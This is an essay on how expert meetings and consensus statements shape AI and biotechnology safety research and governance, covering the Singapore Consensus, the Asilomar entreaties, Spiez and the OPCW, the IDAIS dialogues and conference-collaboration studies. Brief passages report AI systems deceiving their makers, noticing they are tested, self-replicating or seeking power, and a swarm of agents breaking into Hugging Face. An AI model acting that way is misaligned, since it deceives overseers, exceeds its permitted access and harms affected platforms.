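Singapore has twice brought together AI researchers, companies and officials to agree on research priorities. An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and on published research agendas, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST. More than 100 people from 11 countries received the draft, met to discuss it on 26 April 2025 and sent comments. The committee revised it several times.

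The resulting document sorts technical research on AI safety into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The committee avoided some disagreements by leaving out research on AI policy. Researchers use words such as "alignment" and "control" in different ways, so the committee defined them for this document only and did not claim that its definitions were better than others.

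To handle rivalry between companies and countries, the committee looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that each would benefit from sharing even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry. Song and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly share their methods of assessing risk and the thresholds at which a risk requires action.

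They wanted to present "points of broad consensus", but they don't describe a vote, so readers can't tell whether everybody supported a point or a few people disliked it but let it pass.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the document after a second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee were on the new one, which had 14 members. They made four main changes:

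- They made societal resilience, which had been a subsection under control, a fourth main area. Misuse and accidents had increased, and they concluded that prevention alone was not enough.
- They singled out three priorities as critical. These are preventing and withstanding misuse, making models that anyone can download safer, and finding tests and controls that work even when a model recognises that someone is testing it.
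- They sorted the priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety.
- They added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, which can act with little supervision. One is to give an agent only the access it needs, and another is to make sure people can interrupt it.

The first edition mostly surveyed the field. The second gives more guidance on what to work on, and in at least one case it also suggests what doesn't need more study. Bengio and colleagues consider the science on AI-generated images of child abuse comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. A funder could reasonably conclude that getting companies to use existing detection methods would help more than developing another one.

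### Signing separate statements

In February 2025, more than 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, 50 years after the original conference. The organisers of this meeting, called the Spirit of Asilomar, didn't try to produce a single text. They divided the discussion into five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells
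- engineered organisms outside the laboratory
- how to think about biotechnology's future

Participants could switch working groups between sessions, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

Groups of participants then spent three months writing, revising and endorsing statements called "entreaties". *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that an entreaty needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the threshold as 10% of attendees, about the same number, and reports that 27 entreaties passed.

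The 2025 rule almost reversed the 2017 rule, under which just over 10% of attendees could block a principle. In 2025, 10% could publish an entreaty, and people who disagreed could write their own. But participants could support more than one entreaty, so they never had to decide which mattered most. The 27 entreaties had at least 30 supporters each, for a total of at least 810 endorsements, or between two and three per participant.

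One entreaty condemns biological weapons. Another proposes a way to assess the hazards of releasing engineered organisms. A third suggests limiting access to biological AI models according to how dangerous they are, in tiers inspired by laboratory safety levels. It acknowledges that tiers alone would not be enough. One working group had discussed a model whose developers left out genetic data on human viruses, but a user put the data back within a month.

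Abugu (2025), one of the young scientists at the meeting, wrote that it led to a greater awareness of the human side of science, "not consensus." Joff Silberg, a bioscientist at Rice University, told Cernea Clark that some people were frustrated not to get further, but that he considered the meeting "the first leg of a relay race."

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* raises the more serious criticism that entreaties ask other people to act and commit their signers to nothing. In 1975, scientists promised to limit their own experiments, and the National Institutes of Health could turn that promise into official guidelines. Entreaties give regulators no similar promise to turn into rules.

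Most participants in the 1975 meeting did the research in question and could stop doing it. The 2025 meeting also included artists, historians and journalists, who had no experiments to stop. Groups can sometimes also limit research by asking others to act. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked funders not to pay for attempts to make them, and several funders agreed. It helped that the request was specific and easy for the funders to carry out.

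Someone else still has to set priorities among the 27 entreaties. Making Science Public reports that Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis in August 2026 that sorted them into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. The grouping makes the collection easier to use but doesn't settle which entreaty a government or laboratory should act on first.

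| | Who writes the items | What gets an item in | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineering scans | All participants, anonymously | A high average score after discussion | It disappears into the average |
| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | Organisers, then small groups | Support from 90% of attendees | A little over 10% can block an item |
| Singapore Consensus | A committee, using existing agendas | The committee's judgement after comments | The committee rewords the item or leaves it out |
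| Spirit of Asilomar, 2025 | Groups of participants | About 30 named supporters | Dissenters can write their own statement |

### Does a list divide the work?

A list of priorities divides the work only if people with money or laboratories act on it. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from Antarctic research. Antarctic scientists ran a similar horizon scan, then produced a roadmap of the technology, transport, buildings and international cooperation the research would need. Wintle and colleagues report that national Antarctic programmes used the results to guide their investments, and that Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has used annual conservation scans in its planning. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, helped write the Antarctic scan and both bioengineering papers, so this evidence comes partly from people who promote the method.

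Antarctica is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can hardly work there without the ships and stations of a national programme. This lets a few organisations turn a list of priorities into a plan, whereas no organisation has that kind of control over biological engineering.

Kemp and colleagues point to later developments in subjects from the 2017 list, such as the use against Covid-19 of vaccine platforms, which developers can adapt from one disease to another. These developments suggest that participants were good at spotting important subjects, but they don't show that anyone used the list. Similarly, in a 2013 scan, conservationists flagged gene editing as a way to control invasive species, and research on it then grew quickly, but Wintle and colleagues don't claim that the scan caused the growth.

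Evidence about the other lists is weaker. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recites all 23 Asilomar principles. This is a sign of their prestige, but the resolution doesn't give any laboratory a task.

The Singapore Consensus's influence is especially hard to measure, because the committee built the first draft from the agendas of organisations that would do much of the research. If Anthropic now works on an item in the Consensus, it may be following its own earlier plan. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still write that they "hope this consensus can inform research funding". They attribute the changes to new risks and incidents, and don't credit the first edition with any particular project.

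Gaps would be common even if every researcher took the list seriously. Suppose five teams each choose at random from five equally important problems, without knowing what the others have chosen. The chance that no team picks a given problem is (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. On average, about 1.6 of the five problems would have no team, and whenever a problem is left out, at least two teams must be working on the same one.

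The gaps are probably larger than they would be if teams chose at random, because real teams prefer work that is cheap, quick to publish and close to what they already do. Studies of people can cost far more than computational ones. The Singapore priorities include both new benchmarks and real-world trials of how chatbots affect mental health. Researchers already produce benchmarks regularly, so listing both will probably lead to more benchmarks than trials.

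Even when companies have a mutual interest in safety work, each may wait for another to do it first. A company that loses little by sharing a safety test has less reason to keep it secret, but it still has to pay to develop the test, while its rivals get the benefit for free. A government could solve this by funding the work, or a group of companies could split the cost.

Some priorities also fall to people who didn't help write the list. Bengio and colleagues want better screening of synthetic DNA orders around the world, to stop people from obtaining dangerous sequences. DNA manufacturers and biosecurity specialists would have to do much of this, but the contributors' listed affiliations include no DNA manufacturer or biosecurity organisation. Groups such as NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, where AI developers and DNA manufacturers already meet, are better suited to organising it.

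Some duplication is useful because two laboratories that test the same safeguard independently can catch each other's mistakes, as the string theorists and geometers did when they counted curves. Leaving an important problem unstudied is usually worse than having two teams study it separately.

Assigning work is easy when the task is small, as in the horizon scans, where the organisers had at least two people research each shortlisted issue before the workshop. The managers of the wartime radar laboratory could assign much larger tasks because they employed the staff. Conveners lack that authority once a meeting ends, but they could at least publish who is already working on each item, which would help a new team or funder find the gaps.

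### Do consensus texts keep only what nobody opposes?

A common objection to such lists is that a group can agree only on what is already obvious. The objection best fits the 2017 Asilomar principles, since a small minority could remove anything it disliked. Blue and Hogan call for a more critical look at those principles and note that people often cite the Asilomar model as a success in promoting expert consensus and containing public controversy.

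But a statement that nobody opposes inside a meeting may have powerful opponents outside it. One of the 23 principles was that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, who signed it, told the Future of Life Institute that the world's militaries were already in such a race. That made it news that at least 90% of the AI researchers and company leaders at the meeting opposed one, although their statement didn't stop any military from taking part.

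The Singapore Consensus is also less bland than the objection implies. Its 2026 contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, yet its priorities include secure access for outside evaluators and hardware that could let companies prove they are keeping their commitments. Bengio and colleagues also state that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, which is uncomfortable for the companies that had such incidents.

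Contributors could accept such points partly because the document is about research. People who disagree about which AI capabilities should be off limits can all support research on how to define "red lines". This is a good way to keep them working together, and the research may be valuable. But somebody else still has to decide where the lines go, and companies can keep developing their systems in the meantime.

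The objection is weakest against horizon scans, because an issue can get a high average score even if some participants put it last. Participants in the 2020 scan also had to choose between issues, because they couldn't give two the same score. Both teams then published their 20 issues unranked to avoid exaggerating small differences between the scores. That was statistically sensible, but it left out the information that a funder with money for only three projects would most want. Kemp and colleagues did publish the anonymous score sheets, so a determined reader can find out where participants disagreed.

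The 2025 entreaties have the opposite weakness, because the 10% rule allows a statement to pass even if most participants think it is wrong. A government receiving such a statement would need to know how many participants declined to sign it, and why.

Obvious points can still be worth writing down if nobody is acting on them. If experts from rival companies and countries agree on a safeguard that companies still don't use, scientific disagreement is probably not the obstacle. Bengio and colleagues conclude that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers to account. Researchers can recommend these measures but mostly can't put them in place themselves.

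## How do experts and governments work together on these risks?

Researchers can agree that AI companies need stronger incentives, or that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but governments have to write the rules. Governance specialists know which officials can decide, what an inspector could check, and how to word an agreement so it still applies when technology changes. The Carnegie working group on mirror life will need this knowledge to turn a scientific warning into limits that countries can adopt.

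A chemist whose discovery could lead to a new weapon can take it to the Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW also has inspectors, and by 2022 countries had verifiably destroyed more than 99% of their declared chemical weapons. There is no comparable body for a biologist with such a discovery. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system and no effective scientific review. Countries have made many proposals for a review but have not agreed on one, so a member government has to decide to raise the biologist's discovery.

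Neither treaty limits its ban to a list of named substances, so using a newly invented poison as a weapon would already be illegal. But the OPCW uses lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide what to verify, and a new poison might not be on them. A chemist might call for a new ban, while a treaty specialist would know that the ban already exists and that the gap is in the inspections.

### A standing meeting in Switzerland

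Since 2014, scientists, companies and arms-control officials have met about every two years at a Swiss conference called Spiez CONVERGENCE. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, organises it with security researchers from the university ETH Zurich. The name refers to the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. Chemists can now make biological molecules such as DNA, and industry uses biological processes to make chemicals. This overlap creates a problem for officials because chemical and biological weapons are covered by separate treaties.

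The organisers of the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference series choose topics and speakers by asking which research could affect the treaties. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support the series, but Schmidt and Mogl stress in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016* that the conference report is not an official Swiss position. That probably lets participants speculate more freely than they could in a government paper. By March 2026 the organisers had added export controls to the agenda, according to Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026).

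Meeting regularly lets participants withdraw warnings as well as give them. They once feared that people would evade export controls by using 3D printers to make equipment for chemical or biological weapons. When they returned to the subject, they found that the technology had not developed as they had feared. If they had met only once, the warning might have stayed on officials' lists for years.

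In 2021 the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to talk about how someone could misuse its methods. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare the talk, they tested their software and found that it could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules, none of which they made.

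The invitation prompted thought about misuse before the meeting took place. Brackmann and colleagues, who helped run the series, write that this often happens once speakers have agreed to come. They also caution against reading too much into the company's test, because an attacker would still find it easier to use an established chemical weapon than to develop a new one.

### From a conference talk to a treaty body

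The company's researchers published their findings in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They asked for discussion at major scientific conferences, controlled access to some models, a hotline for reporting misuse, and better ethics training, especially for computing students. Four years later, a working group of the OPCW's advisory board published 16 recommendations on AI. The steps between the two are well documented, except for how they are connected.

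| Step | Date | Evidence that the previous step led to it |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests its software | 2021 | Strong: its researchers say they did it for the Spiez talk |
| The researchers publish a paper | March 2022 | Strong: they describe the invitation as its origin |
| The OPCW's board holds a workshop on AI in chemistry | June 2022 | Timing only: the board had recommended studying AI in 2018 |
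| The OPCW sets up a working group on AI | January 2025 | Good: the board recommended it |
| The group publishes its recommendations | March 2026 | Strong: this was the group's job |
| A binding rule | None so far | |

The evidence that Spiez influenced the OPCW therefore ends in the spring of 2022. The working group's *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026) traces the OPCW's interest in AI to 2012, two years before the first Spiez conference, and does not mention Spiez in its account of the background.

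Officials knew about the conferences. An OPCW handout for diplomats listed the latest Spiez report (OPCW, 2016), and Mogl and Schmidt briefed delegates at a review conference of the chemical weapons treaty (*Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, 2018). The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, opened the 2022 conference (Spiez Laboratory, *Spiez CONVERGENCE*, 2024). The company's head, Ekins, also spoke at a US government seminar on chemical security (Ekins, 2024). Some of this very likely affected how officials thought about AI, but they might well have set up the same working group without it.

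The working group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. It wants the OPCW to warn companies whose AI tools help chemists plan how to make molecules, especially companies that let anyone use the tools without checks. It also wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. Both recommendations resemble what the company's researchers had asked for, but they are advice to the OPCW and its member countries, so they don't require AI companies to do anything yet.

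### A handover within days

A 2025 workshop in California shortened the usual delay between scientists' discussions and officials' work. On 27 February, just after the Spirit of Asilomar meeting on biotechnology, 50 scholars, officials and industry leaders met at Stanford University. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at the university, hosted them with the OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries. Drew Endy, who worked at Hoover, had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, and the workshop covered the same five themes. The hosts intended the discussions to inform recommendations that the OECD was already writing for its members.

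Participants in the Asilomar meeting took another three months to finish their 27 entreaties, so the officials at Stanford heard the arguments before there was a final text. This timing helps because officials can explain what they need while scientists are still drafting. It also makes influence harder to trace, since there is no finished statement from the workshop to compare with later OECD advice. The only evidence is Hoover's announcement, which records what the hosts hoped would happen.

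### The FBI and the amateur biologists

In the United States, the FBI sought out scientists, who usually have to find the right official themselves. It set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2006, after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. By May 2012, its agents had held more than 20 free biosecurity workshops, according to Science, Safety, Security Quarterly's *FBI Connects Science and Security Communities* (2012). The agents already knew how to reach universities, but amateur biologists, who often worked in shared community laboratories, had no employer or safety committee for the FBI to call.

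Edward You, an FBI agent who had trained as a molecular biologist, led the effort to meet amateur biologists. In a 2010 talk transcribed on diyhpl.us, he told an open-science audience that the FBI was not a regulator and could no longer wait until after an attack to act. The US biosecurity board that soon afterwards reviewed the bird flu papers also studied how to make amateurs aware that others could misuse their work (NSABB, 2011). According to *Becoming biohackers* (2013), agents in 56 FBI offices contacted leading figures in the movement.

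In June 2012 the FBI brought amateur biologists from several countries to Walnut Creek, California, for three days, including members of well-known community laboratories in New York, Manchester and Copenhagen. Their willingness to attend is a sign of some trust, and Motherboard later described a growing relationship between the FBI and the biohackers.

The FBI's methods also made people uneasy. O'Reilly's *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*, a first-hand account, describes agents who kept explaining that they worked for the "new FBI", not the "old FBI". Some stood up and gave personal testimony about the difference, which reminded O'Reilly of an evangelical church. The agents plainly expected the amateurs to be suspicious. You's assurance that the FBI did not regulate anyone was true but only partly comforting, because the FBI could still investigate and arrest the amateurs.

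Motherboard points out that police often don't understand a new technology well enough to ask the right questions, and the amateurs could teach them. In return, an amateur who saw something worrying would know whom to call. But a friendly relationship also lets the police watch a community, and an amateur can't tell how an agent will use a conversation. The FBI made contacts through the meetings, but it is unknown whether those contacts prevented any harm.

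### Talks between rival countries

Suspicion is a bigger obstacle when the two sides are rival governments. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American AI models, and China called the accusation groundless. By then, AI scientists from both countries had been meeting for three years in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues are unofficial, so the scientists can discuss ideas that neither government is ready to propose. They share some advantages with the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, though the scientists publish joint statements after their meetings.

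The first dialogue took place in Oxford in 2023. Its founding members include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of China. At the second, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants signed a statement warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. They also listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, deceiving its makers, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

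On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from an organisation that helps run the dialogues, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm". A news story reposted by Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. However, attending a meeting and praising a statement commit a government to little, and neither account mentions a change in Chinese policy.

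The third dialogue, in Venice that September, added more governance experts, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes its subject as how to enforce the red lines. Enforcement requires someone to check compliance, and the participants proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that countries could give market access only to companies that meet global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) records that the Venice group also called for emergency plans and for research into ways to verify developers' claims.

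The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that do not follow human intentions. At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, they discussed people who misuse AI. Their declaration calls on states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Rival states may find it easier to agree on this threat, since a criminal or terrorist with a powerful model could attack either side.

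On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States and China had set up an official dialogue on AI. He said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks this could work without mutual trust because both sides only have to accept that they share some weaknesses.

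The Venice statement had called for incident reporting two years earlier, but Lim and Kok do not connect the two. Governments have long used direct lines of communication to manage crises, so officials could easily have thought of this one themselves. Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have failed when needed. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

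The proposed system also leaves out private companies, which would often be the first to know about an incident. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. If the companies involved in an incident like this delay telling their own government, that government has nothing to pass on to the other government.

### An official account of the evidence

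Governments also commission scientists directly. In 2023, countries at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025, and the second, also chaired by him, on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union, one each, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts had full discretion over the content.

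The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out. This makes the report easier for governments to support, because a minister can accept that a risk exists without promising to act on it. It also makes the report's influence hard to see, since there are no recommendations to compare with later laws. The best-documented use of the first edition was by other researchers, who drew on it to write the Singapore Consensus.

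A regular review can at least show how quickly the evidence is changing. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Since the review's first edition, some leading models had shown early signs of deception and of awareness of their situation. Bengio thought it was now up to policymakers to act.

The second edition came out in time for India's AI Impact Summit later that February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and the new name reflects a broader agenda. Many governments worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits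 reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, first. Most other groups put safety first. Experts who talk only about dangers may therefore find that the officials they most need to persuade have other priorities.

The UN now has its own scientific panel, which published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. A second assessment could reassure countries that distrust the first, as long as different people write it. But many of the same experts on AI risk work in both official and unofficial channels. Four founding members of the unofficial dialogues, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, also worked on the official *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They can carry ideas quickly between the two groups, but when both groups give the same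 warning, a government should not count it as two independent opinions.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government proposes four guardrails:

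- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Experts had an unusually direct influence on this proposal. The AI Security Institute, the government's team of AI specialists, had written to Burnham the day before, and Burnham cited conversations with its staff and with the heads of AI companies. Scientists inside a government can reach its leader much faster than those who work through conferences and treaty bodies. So far, these experts have influenced a speech and a negotiating plan but no rules.

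The institute's letter also shows a problem with the first guardrail. The institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). No developer could therefore honestly sign a compact that required a guarantee that AI does what people want. Negotiators could instead ask for things an inspector can check, such as whether staff can shut a system down and how quickly they report a failure. The institute plans to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

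The G20 is a sensible choice because both the United States and China belong to it, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. They are also the two countries with the most to lose from limits on their leading companies. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). If the negotiations drag on, British AI companies could have neither a compact nor a dedicated law to follow in the meantime.

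## Do meetings change who works together and what they believe?

Britain's plan for a compact, the Cambridge conferences and the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists all rest on the hope that people who meet will go on to work together, or at least come closer to agreeing. Organisers can usually list who came and what they later published, but they can't know what the same people would have done without the meeting.

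Researchers can only tell whether meetings change who works together and what they believe by comparing people who met with people who didn't. Economists and network scientists have made this comparison at ordinary scientific conferences, tracking who worked together afterwards. Forecasting researchers have measured whether months of argument change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

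### Ninety minutes in the same room

In November 2011 Harvard University invited its life scientists to apply for $50,000 grants to find new medical uses for advanced imaging, such as PET scans. To apply, they had to attend one of three identical evening events. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 402 researchers at these events to twelve rooms, four each night, with 28 to 43 people in each. Each researcher had a poster describing a medical problem and what they needed to solve it. Half of them stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

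Everyone heard the same introduction and afterwards received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Pairs of people who came on the same night therefore differed mainly in whether they had spent 90 minutes in the same room. About a month later, Boudreau and colleagues counted the pairs who applied for a grant together.

Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28% applied together, compared with 0.16% of pairs in different rooms, an increase of about 75%. That amounted to 19 pairs, when about 11 would have applied together anyway.

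These percentages are tiny because most pairs of scientists never work together. A room of 36 people contains 36 × 35 ÷ 2 = 630 pairs, so the expected number of pairs who apply together is:

- **Without the session:** 630 × 0.16% = about 1.0
- **With the session:** 630 × 0.28% = about 1.8

The session therefore adds roughly three-quarters of a joint application per room. It takes 54 hours of the researchers' time, or about 70 hours for each extra pair. Whether that time is well spent depends on the work the pair goes on to do. Boudreau and colleagues didn't follow the teams to publication, but reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who hadn't.

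The estimate is also imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, so the session may have barely changed the chance of a joint application or may have doubled it. In their simplest comparison, the effect is significant only at the 10% level.

The effect was concentrated among people who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. The shares that Boudreau and colleagues report imply that 11 of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same area, against about 3 expected without the session. The other 8 pairs worked in different areas, against 8 expected. So the session had no detectable effect on people from different specialties. (Boudreau and colleagues describe the rise within a specialty as one from 0.35% to 0.94%, but the second figure seems to be the size of the increase, since their counts imply a rise from about 0.4%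 to 1.3%.)

They suggest that people in the same area had enough common ground to turn a conversation into a plan. Changing specialty is also hard in medicine, so a neurologist who hears a good idea about the liver may have no use for it. If either explanation is right, introducing virologists to AI researchers may not lead them to work together.

The grant programme was meant for teams that combined imaging experts with clinicians who knew the diseases, and the result for these mixed pairs is more hopeful. Nine of the same-room pairs were an imaging expert and a clinician, against five or six expected, about the same proportional increase as for everyone else. Perhaps people with different training can make good use of a short meeting when they study the same illness. The numbers are too small to be sure, but this would fit Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's advice to AI safety and AI ethics researchers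 to start from shared problems.

Harvard's organisers offered money, and everyone already worked within one university system, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Even so, attending the same session raised a pair's chance of applying together only about a hundredth as much as having written a paper together before, which raised it by about 12 percentage points. Simply attending on the same night made no significant difference.

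### Smaller groups, bigger effects

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American non-profit funder, runs three-day conferences called Scialogs, where organisers assign about 50 early-career scientists to a series of small groups. At the end, participants write proposals in teams of two to four, and the funder pays for the best. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four of these conferences, on subjects from energy storage to astrophysics. The researchers knew who had sat with whom, who had known each other before, and who wrote a proposal together.

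They estimated how much time each pair had spent talking to each other by assuming that everyone in a group speaks for an equal amount of time. In a session of T minutes with N people, each pair gets 2T/N minutes of "effective" time. A 30-minute session for four people gives each pair 15 minutes, while a 75-minute session for twelve gives each pair only 12.5.

Pairs who wrote a proposal together had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who didn't, equal to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four. On its own this is only a correlation, because the organisers used information about participants to form the groups and might have put together people who were likely to get on anyway.

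Zajdela and colleagues checked this for one of the conferences. The organisers had chosen its schedule from many that their software had produced with almost equal scores. The researchers took 2,500 of the alternatives and calculated how much time the eventual collaborators would have spent together under each. The collaborators had spent more time together under the real schedule than they would have under more than 99% of the alternatives, which would be unlikely if time together had no effect. The few exceptions had the same small groups as the real schedule and differed only in the larger ones.

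This is good evidence that the small groups caused some of the teams to form, though weaker than evidence from random assignment would be. Among people who had not known each other, the odds of writing a proposal together were 0.15 for pairs who had shared a small session and 0.017 for pairs who had not but could have under another schedule, a ratio of 8.7.

Scialog participants came to form teams with each other, and they wrote their proposals before going home. At Harvard, two-thirds of the applications included only one attendee. That probably explains some of the difference between the two results, and group size may explain more. Three of the six people who wrote the Scialog paper worked for the organisation that runs the conferences, so they had an interest in a good result, but they also reported that time together had no significant effect on whether a proposal won funding.

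The researchers then modelled how conversations lead people to form teams. In their simplest model, a pair's chance of teaming up rises while they talk and falls after they part. Another model adds a threshold. Once two people have talked intensively for long enough, they remember each other and their chance of teaming up stays high. This model fitted better than seven others at all four conferences, although only narrowly at the astrophysics one, where many people already knew each other. If this model is right, organisers may help more teams form by arranging fewer, longer conversations than by giving everyone a few minutes with everyone else.

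In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) studied teams of three at the same four conferences. They compared 52 trios who wrote a proposal with nearly 114,000 possible trios who did not. Spending half an hour together in a group of three, or an hour and a half in a group of nine, was associated with 22 times the odds of becoming a team. When only two of the three had met, the same amount of time was associated with 2.4 times the odds.

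The starting odds were about 1 in 20,000, so 22 times those odds is still only about 1 in 900. Zajdela and Landry didn't repeat the comparison with alternative schedules, and they say their results are not causal evidence. Three people may need to talk together to form a good team, but the organisers may also have grouped people whose interests already matched.

### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

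Harvard and Scialog both offered grants, but most conferences don't. People go to them to present papers and see colleagues. In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. The cancellation is a natural experiment because the storm was unrelated to who was about to write a paper with whom.

Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, followed 17,467 academics to measure the effect of cancelling a political science meeting. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. The cancellation reduced people's likelihood of writing an article with someone else due to attend by 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) reported the researchers' estimate that 76 papers never appeared as a result.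 Some of these people presumably wrote other papers instead, so political science may have lost fewer than 76 papers overall.

The same team also found that conferences seem to loosen the clusters in the co-authorship network, so that people write less exclusively within their usual circle. Of the findings in these studies, this is the closest to what a meeting between risk communities is meant to achieve. Teams formed at conferences that did take place also produced more successful papers, especially if the members were new to each other or worked in different places. This second finding is an association, which may arise because ambitious researchers are more likely both to attend conferences and to write good papers. In a companion study of 29,142 articles, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to show that conferences increase academic impact.

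| Study | Why some people met and others didn't | Main result | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2012 | Random assignment to rooms | Joint applications rose from 0.16% to 0.28% of pairs | Yes, but the size is uncertain |
| Scialog, pairs | Organisers chose one of many similar schedules | 8.7 times the odds after sharing a small session | Probably |
| Scialog, trios | The same conferences, without a test of other schedules | 22 times the odds after half an hour as a trio | Unknown |
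| Hurricane Isaac | A storm cancelled the meeting | 16% fall in writing with another attendee | Probably |

### Four months of argument about extinction

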